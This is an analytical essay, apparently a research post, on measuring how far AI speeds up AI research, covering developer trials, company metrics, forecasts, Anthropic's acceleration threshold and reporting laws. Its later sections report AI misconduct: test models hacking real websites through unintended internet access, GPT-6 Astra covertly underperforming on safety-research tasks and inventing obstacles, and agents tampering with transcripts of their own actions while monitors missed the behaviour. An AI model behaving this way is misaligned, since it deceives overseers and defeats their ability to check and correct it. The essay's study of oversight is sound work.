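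The result depends more on what the extra code is worth. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's developer trial, programmers who could use AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task. Correcting for a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1. Longer code probably does not explain the whole rise, because output grew from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, to 5.8 times in early 2026.

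Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching agents work and a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks. Such code raises the count without advancing research much. Kwa's central estimate of researcher speed-up is 2.5, but this could be too low because it assumes AI doesn't help with reading, planning or writing. A 1.3-fold gain on those tasks would raise the simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

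With Kwa's 2.5 in Cotra's first two steps, software research goes about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times. That is the lower end of what METR would have found unsurprising. Part of the difference may be real growth, since Kwa's data come from the spring and METR's conclusion is about October. Kwa and Cotra also calculate differently. Kwa thinks a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 would double overall research and development, but that calculation doesn't separate training compute from software or allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

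### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A randomised trial would normally give better evidence than any of these calculations. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks in advance, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one, and the developers recorded how long the work took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). According to Kwa, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

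The slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI tools, which no longer applies at Anthropic. But the developers' misjudgement of the time they spent still matters. On a task that took an hour without AI, a typical developer would have needed about 71 minutes with it while believing it had taken about 50. Waiting for a model may feel easier than working, and people rarely see how long the same task would have taken without help.

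METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect. METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

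Some people refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Some participants could not say how long a task took because they worked on something else while agents ran. METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speed-up.

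The refusals may themselves be a sign that AI is speeding up work, since people who expect it to save them a lot of time are the most likely to refuse. But such expectations were wrong in 2025, so refusals can't replace measurement. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone does the same tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI, instead of assigning each task. That would stop developers from picking tasks but make them harder to recruit.

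### Company measures, from most to least reliable

| Measure | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success on real research tasks at OpenAI | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Staff choose which tasks to hand over |
| Work AI does with only high-level supervision at Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic rates its own work |
| Code merged per person at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code may add little value |
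| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | 1.4 to 12 times | People misjudge their speed |
| Share of code written by AI | Nearly all at leading companies | Little room for a further rise |

The success rates rank highest because they concern the outcomes of actual research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents, working unaided, complete tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Staff may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would make their improvement look smaller than it is.

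A modest change in success rates can determine whether an agent saves time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes one hour, and the person must do the whole task themselves if the agent fails. At a success rate of 23%, the person spends 3.3 hours on average, longer than doing the task alone. The average falls to 2.6 hours at 46% and 1.6 hours at 79%. In this example, the agent saves time if it succeeds on more than a third of attempts. Success rates could therefore give earlier warning than measures of overall progress, provided the company also records how long the explaining and checking take.

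Anthropic's figure for work with only high-level supervision covers more of the research process, but depends on the company's definitions. If AI did 26% of the work and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from AI's help with closely supervised work. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead research there by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be almost complete by the end of that year. The first quarter of the work may be the easiest to automate, so the curve could flatten. People may also move to new kinds of work that the original categories don't cover, as the expanding pie view predicts.

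Staff surveys cover parts of the job that code counts miss, but their results vary widely with the question. In a survey published in May 2026 (METR, 2026), the median estimates were that AI made people's work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. The value estimates are more relevant to progress, because AI can speed up work that isn't very valuable. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. This trend may be more reliable than the individual estimates if people overestimate by a similar amount each year, but nobody has checked whether they do.

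Anthropic's April survey put the speed-up from AI at about fourfold. Redwood Research, in an essay on the survey, considers a true fourfold speed-up of all staff activities very unlikely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated a twofold speed-up in coding after weighing the survey, METR's developer trial and other evidence. Anthropic concluded at the time that AI had sped up overall progress by well under a factor of two, with most of the benefit in engineering rather than research judgement. That can be consistent with a much larger speed-up for each employee.

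Surveys that ask what AI can replace have similar problems. METR (2026) notes in a comparison of measures that 4 of 18 Anthropic respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its software. If the 18 were a random sample, the true share among all staff could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised its framing, small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

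The share of code written by AI is the weakest of these measures. It rose early, and now that AI writes nearly all the code, it cannot show whether research is still speeding up. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Reviewing code before merging it, which one reader said good companies do, may remove faulty code but does not ensure that anyone needed the program.

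### Records that would say more

Companies already have some of the missing information. Kwa's calculation could give a narrower estimate if Anthropic disclosed how much of their time researchers now spend coding. If that share had fallen from 50% to 17%, the eightfold rise in code would imply that AI makes coding 23 times as fast and that other work has become the bottleneck. If it had risen to 70%, the same rise in code would imply that AI makes coding 5.7 times as fast and that researchers can use the extra code productively. A regular log of working time would show such a shift, and researchers would not have to guess how fast they would be without AI.

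A rise in spending on computing relative to salaries could also be a sign that AI is replacing research labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The true cost to OpenAI may be far lower, so a useful figure would have to be based on internal costs. It would also have to separate AI assistance from experiments and training. A high share of spending on AI assistance would show that AI had become a large input to research, but the company would still need to measure what it got for the money.

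Better surveys would help too. METR recommends larger samples, more careful framing and finer answer options, along with indicators that change earlier. A company could ask the same people the same questions each quarter and compare their answers with task times and success rates from its logs. That would show how much its staff overestimate their speed, and whether the error changes as they get used to new tools.

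None of these records would show whether people can still supervise research as it speeds up. To find out, a company would have to track how much AI-written work people inspect, how often they find serious faults, and how often agents get around restrictions. It would also need to compare how much safety research and capabilities research have each sped up. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

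## Which signs moved before the jumps of 2024 to 2026?

Researchers can test the signs against three recent events: the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AI solving famous mathematical problems between September and November 2026. For each sign, they need the date it moved and the date outsiders could see that it had, which are sometimes many months apart.

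### Reasoning models, September 2024

The best ECI score rose by about ten points in the second half of 2024, including the 6.6-point step to o1-mini and the faster growth that followed. The old trend would have added three points, so this counts as a jump.

Some of the method was public. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more mathematics problems when they write out intermediate steps, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. Outsiders knew the direction of the work two months ahead, but not how much it would achieve.

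The index itself appears to have moved first, because Epoch dates the break to April, five months before o1-mini, but this lead may come from the fitting method. A fit that joins two straight lines puts the break where they cross, and a one-off step up moves the crossing earlier. With slopes of 6 and 14 points a year, a step of s points in September moves it back by s/8 years. A step of 3.3 points would therefore put the break in April even if nothing unusual happened before September.

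The break also took a long time to confirm. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that time horizons might have grown faster since 2024, but they had only six data points. Epoch AI published its full comparison of trends 19 months after o1-mini. Epoch points out that developers began using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per question within the same few months, so the trends cannot show which change mattered most. Neither training compute nor pretraining loss had given any sign of the break.

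### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd estimated from Anthropic's own index that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two. Outside estimates put it on the existing trend of the public ECI. A reader pointed out in a comment on Todd's essay that both results come from the same Anthropic scores. The first compares Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models, and the second compares it with the best models from every company. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so a large step for the company could still match the existing trend for the whole field.

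METR estimated that an early version had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 18 hours after two months of progress and about 38 hours after six. Both figures fall within the interval, so the measurement does not distinguish two months of progress from six.

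Todd had proposed a better test, whether Mythos's time horizon at 80% reliability would reach six hours. It reached three hours in April, up from about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.4 doublings in two months, compared with 0.6 at the usual pace. Mythos was therefore ahead of the trend on this measure, but by less than Anthropic's index implied.

Several public metrics moved in the preceding months. Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon was slightly above trend in February, but well within its error bars, and its 80% horizon was on trend or slightly below. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, an annual growth rate of 81-fold. The price of renting AI chips, which normally falls about 30% a year, rose 30% over about four months that spring. All of this could reflect demand for existing coding agents, so it was weak evidence that a much better model was coming.

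People still disagree about whether Mythos's gain came from its size or marked the start of a faster trend. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, from which Todd infers that it was about five times larger. If an unusual increase in training compute caused the gain, Anthropic could not keep repeating it. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, as one would expect if size made the difference. But Anthropic has not published the compute figures. Ryan Greenblatt guesses around 10²⁷ FLOP, which would put Mythos roughly on the industry's long-run trend in training compute, so even a large increase for Anthropic might not have been unusual for the field.

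The case for a faster trend depends on Anthropic's later models, which kept scoring above the old trend line. METR's chart may contain less independent evidence for it than it appears to, because two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay thinks they are versions of the same pretrained models.

AI assistance probably did not cause the step itself, and Todd reached the same judgment at the time. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it withheld the details. In February, its researchers had estimated a median twofold speed-up from Opus 4.6.

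### Famous mathematical problems, autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof by an AI model so far, "by a significant margin". In October, OpenAI released more than 700 further proofs at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical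 arguments.

This event had the clearest early signs of the three. When Epoch AI introduced a set of open problems in *FrontierMath* early in 2026, it already thought it likely that AI would soon solve problems no human had. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the results that followed: OpenAI's AI disproved the unit distance conjecture on 20 May, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July that he had found with Claude, and OpenAI announced results on ten more problems on 1 August. The May result gave three and a half months' warning of Navier–Stokes and six months' of Riemann.

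Such announcements are hard to use as a sign because companies report their successes but not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who made this objection in a lecture that summer. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI vice president had also wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that other people had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

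The most careful measurement gave almost no warning. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 difficult open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. A week later OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

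The benchmark missed the jump partly because it tested different models and capped spending at $300 per attempt. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working simultaneously on that problem and using 130 billion output tokens. At the price Willison (2026) uses in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million, more than 20,000 times the benchmark's limit. Epoch spent over $220,000 on attempts at the 68 problems with Astra, about eleven times the cost of the original run, but the number solved rose only from two to five. More money alone therefore made little difference at that scale, but nobody has published a test of Astra with a budget of millions.

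OpenAI had been training the model it used only since 28 August. It says a "step change" in the model's performance was one reason it tried the Millennium problems, so even this internal sign came only eleven days before the announcement. Rumours that someone else had solved two of the problems also prompted the attempt. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on the six open problems: "We didn't expect it to solve any."

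There is a dispute over how much of this was the model's own ability. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year with the help of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work, and that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. OpenAI's staff also chose the most promising problem and passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

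OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall faster in February, seven months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, but outsiders learned of this only in November. The ECI showed nothing unusual in September. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and a rise of 14 points a year from there would give about 165. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 166. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version. An index that averages over many skills can stay on trend while one skill improves faster than the rest. The share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use had risen before the announcement, from 4% in April to 25% in August, but Epoch published that figure ten days after it.

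### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated the speed of progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

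| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
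| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, was too fast on most measures. In February 2026, two of its creators put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. The predicted score on a software engineering benchmark was 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. However, the scenario's revenue forecast was too low.

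The FrontierMath forecast was further off than the percentages suggest. A model that scores 40%, the record at the end of 2025, solves two problems for every three it fails, while one that scores 94% solves almost 16 for every one it fails. The odds of solving a problem rose more than twentyfold in about nine months. Todd had forecast 97% for 2030, and his two forecasts imply that the same rise would take three years.

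Todd's scoring is limited because he graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. Many of the questions also depend on the same pace of progress, so several misses may reflect a single mistake. He and most other forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Lacking signs or discounting them

Todd attributes his early errors to discounting a sign, the faster trend he could already see in early 2025. He did not know whether it would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old pace and the new one, which was reasonable with only a few months of data. He also misread percentages, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, although both are doublings. He says his forecasts were more accurate by the end of 2025, once he had corrected both mistakes.

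In mathematics, forecasters had warning signs but did not know what they implied. Todd overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. FrontierMath scores could not measure that gap. The open problems that AI solved from May onwards were better evidence, but the first Millennium result followed in under four months.

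People continued to discount the evidence after Navier–Stokes. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. A 10% forecast can be sound even when the event happens, so this one case does not prove the superforecasters wrong. Forecasters outside OpenAI had never seen the loss curve, so they could not have discounted it.

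### Three events against the signs

| Sign | Reasoning models | Mythos Preview | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | On trend | Not published | Not published |
| Pretraining loss | Quiet | Quiet at Anthropic until Mythos | Moved 7 months before, public 2 months after |
| ECI | Break dated 5 months before, possibly an artefact | Quiet | Quiet in September |
| Time horizon | Moved 1 month after | Slightly high 2 months before | Too few long tasks to tell |
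| New training method or loop | Press reports 2 months before | None known | None known |
| AI speeding up research | Quiet | Staff reports of a twofold gain 2 months before | Rising since March, public 2 months after |
| Easier versions of the same ability | Written reasoning since 2022 | Better agents 2 months before | Open problems 3½ months before |

The last row is the easiest to fill in with hindsight, though it looks the most useful. Almost any new ability has a weaker predecessor, but people know which one to look for only after the new ability appears. None of the other signs gave clear public warning of all three events.

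Even a perfect record over three jumps would prove little. If seven worthless signs each had a 50% chance of appearing before any given jump, independently of one another, there would be a 61% chance that at least one preceded all three. Even a good sign, one that precedes 80% of jumps, has only a 51% chance of preceding all three.

The three events are also not a fair sample, because they were chosen for being striking. They differ in kind, too. Mythos falls just short of a jump on Anthropic's index and may not be one for the field as a whole, while the mathematics results may partly be a threshold crossing that OpenAI reached by spending far more on each problem. The table also omits false alarms, such as the October 2025 claim about the Erdős problems. To count them, someone would have to record each sign every month, before knowing which months will matter.

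## Would a warning be seen and acted on in time?

A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it before the jump. Signs that AI is speeding up AI research first appear inside a company, often when staff start using a new model. Somebody then has to notice the change, check that it is real, decide what to do and put safeguards in place while models keep improving. Outsiders usually learn of these signs only when the company tells them.

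### Where the time goes

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, or about 2.5 months. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, time horizons grow over that period by a factor of

2^(2.5/3.6) ≈ 1.6.

An assessor who studied only the models available on the first day of an assessment would describe systems well behind those in use on the last day. METR kept adding new data, so its conclusion applied to October rather than August, but it needed another week to publish.

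Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which describes the company's models as of 15 July, shows how later steps add to the delay. The last column below assumes the same doubling time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time horizon (15 July = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Date the risk report describes | 1.0 |
| 14 August | Report is public | 1.2 |
| 20 October | METR reviews the section on misalignment | 1.8 |
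| 5 November | METR reviews the section on automated research | 2.0 |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met its threshold | 2.1 |

Time horizons would have doubled by the time readers could compare Anthropic's account of automated research with an outsider's. Lighter checks are not always faster. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, yet it came out more than two months after the public version. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, a period in which time horizons would have grown by only about 9%. But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview.

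A company has to allow for the whole delay when it chooses a trigger. If an assessment takes eleven weeks and building safeguards takes another six months, horizons grow about fivefold in that time. To have safeguards ready for agents with a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, the company would have to start the assessment when the horizon was about 32 hours. Public models had already reached up to 27 hours in November.

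That calculation assumes somebody notices the sign at once. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened.

Evidence can also go unnoticed in logs that nobody has examined. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models in Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Its routine monitoring of internal AI use has to discard most alerts because researchers can read only about 50 transcripts a week. A second automatic filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but for two kinds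 of monitoring it also discards most genuine problems.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the best-documented early-warning threshold for automated research. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, there could be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires three things:

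- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the pace it would expect without significant AI help. This must also be twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continued, progress would have to seem likely to accelerate further.

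In its February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected to the flawed staff survey and said Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. That evidence came after the model's release, too late to have served as a warning.

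By August it was much harder to tell whether the models had crossed the threshold. METR had calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version of that month's report. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

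The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the measurement error. METR's 95% interval for the pace in October ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If the July figure was about as uncertain, there was a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. A company that acted only once it was 95% sure its pace had doubled would wait for a measurement of about 2.6, while one that acted unless it was 95% sure its pace had not doubled would act at about 1.5. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling but does not specify how sure the company has to be, which matters more than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

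On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a further amendment that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

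It is sensible for an early-warning threshold to count expected progress, because a benchmark trend reflects research already done, and a company that waits for the trend to bend will always be late. But outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material it had METR leave out, and it did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. The public learned of it because companies selling shares must disclose material risks to investors, and no AI law required the disclosure.

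How much warning the threshold gives depends on what counts as normal progress. Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "potential early warning". It describes the acute danger as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective compute within a year. In the policy's own example, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase, well below that range. At the faster growth estimated earlier for recent years, doubling the pace means about a thousandfold increase, so the warning would come when progress was already at the low end of the dangerous range.

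### What crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy lists work that the company plans to do:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
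- test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its reward programme for such discoveries;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

Some of this work had begun by April, when Anthropic reported that it had launched the planned security projects. A threshold is meant to settle the response in advance, but in November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met it.

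The policy also may not guarantee outside review yet. It guarantees a full external review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company met the threshold on the basis of future models, so it may not yet have such a model. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request a review at any time but had not done so for the August report.

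The policy does provide for a delay if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In that case, Anthropic will hold back development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. But rivals also keep their best models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have the evidence this clause requires.

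Anthropic defends the weaker obligations as a response to a collective action problem. In earlier versions of the policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

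This argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and would not slow down. It applies less to measures that would take Anthropic little time, such as publishing the basis for its November decision. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that the point of promising to act if a certain event occurs is to keep the promise even when the event then looks harmless. He expects companies to change a threshold that proves inconvenient, but also to take precautions against an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed one.

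### Why a test can read too low

Even a test run in time can miss a dangerous ability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident in its August assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The assessment concerned Model 2, which the company was using internally but did not plan to release.

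Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview looked small on one of Anthropic's measures and larger on another. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month's progress. On CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Someone watching only the capabilities index would have missed much of the improvement in the ability that mattered most for speeding up research.

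A model may also perform below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as research to improve capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

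The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find its exact cause. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The result therefore does not show that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to pass a safety test. But a low score looks the same whatever its cause, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

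If a model capable of scoring 85% on CoBench fell short in the same proportion as Astra did, it would score 53%, slightly below Mythos Preview. Nobody has reported such a shortfall on CoBench, and describing a test as capabilities research might avoid it. The more immediate danger is that a company comparing AI's performance on safety and capabilities research could conclude that AI was not much help with safety work, when the model was withholding some of its effort.

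Evaluators can look for this by giving the same tasks with different stated purposes, but they need many items. Reliably telling a 10% success rate from a 16% one takes about 490 independent items for each stated purpose. With only 50 each, the expected counts are 5 and 8 successes, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Evaluators also need records that the model cannot alter. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

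### A pause, or a duty to report

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough research note from March 2025, proposes a specific response to warning signs. It considers AI extremely dangerous if it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023. It recommends that the company pause if the pace of software progress has already doubled and AI is plausibly the cause, or if AI can do so many research tasks by itself that a threefold pace may be near. The company could continue only with strong safeguards, including security against theft by governments and an independent body that approves high-stakes decisions.

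Forethought would count the pace as doubled when a company makes three years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in 18 months. The long window guards against a lucky streak, but it uses up the lead time. Suppose the pace starts at its old level and doubles every year. Progress over the 18 months up to time t, measured in years at the old pace, is

(2^t − 2^(t−1.5)) / ln 2.

This reaches three after about 20 months, when the current pace is 3.2 times the old one and past the danger level. Forethought also suggests a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, for cases where AI is very probably the cause. That test would trigger after 15 months, about four months before the pace tripled. Forethought warns that measuring the pace gives little notice of a *sudden* acceleration. On these figures, its main test is also too slow for a fairly gradual one, so the separate test of research tasks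 is essential.

Anthropic's threshold comes later than Forethought's because it covers progress from all sources. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve about 2.9 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. So, apart from differences in the baseline, Anthropic's early warning is close to the level that Forethought already considers extremely dangerous.

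Other thresholds differ even more. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of fivefold acceleration. They warn that differences between companies make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a company has crossed the threshold, and could encourage a race towards lower standards.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. The reports could cover AI's share of research, the growth in training efficiency, and how a company divides its research spending among people, chips for experiments, and chips that run AI researchers. They could also cover how the company decides to expand its internal use of research systems, who oversees those systems, and what has gone wrong with them.

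Auditors could also test models before internal use, or work inside the company. The proposal draws partly on America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants. It also recommends preparing tools in advance, such as ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre.

Reports would have helped with the dispute over July, because an auditor could have seen the unredacted figures months earlier, but they would not have settled how to respond to those figures. Forethought's plan specifies a response but leaves the company to judge whether the trigger has occurred, while Chan and colleagues offer policymakers a range of responses without tying any to a level. A workable scheme needs both an outside measurement and a response chosen in advance.

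### What current law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest to covering this problem. It requires large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Time horizons would grow 1.8-fold over a three-month gap between summaries. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but faster research does not count as one.

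The act counts a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer might therefore owe California no summary for a model below that level, even if the model was substantially speeding up the developer's research.

The European Union's AI Act sets a shorter deadline for a less informative sign. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets or will meet the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Chan and colleagues' criticism of existing reporting rules also applies to New York's law of December 2025.

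The American government has acted quickly on public releases. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* describes how OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess its abilities, then released it to the public about two weeks later. But a check at release comes after the developer's staff have had access to the model, and it would not apply at all to a model like Model 2.

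### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

Measurement requires fairly few people. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so continuous assessment of five companies would need about a dozen people, plus the time of the companies' own staff. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest duties for companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed a set level of ability. A pause could be a much greater burden than measurement, because it would postpone medical and other benefits along with the risks.

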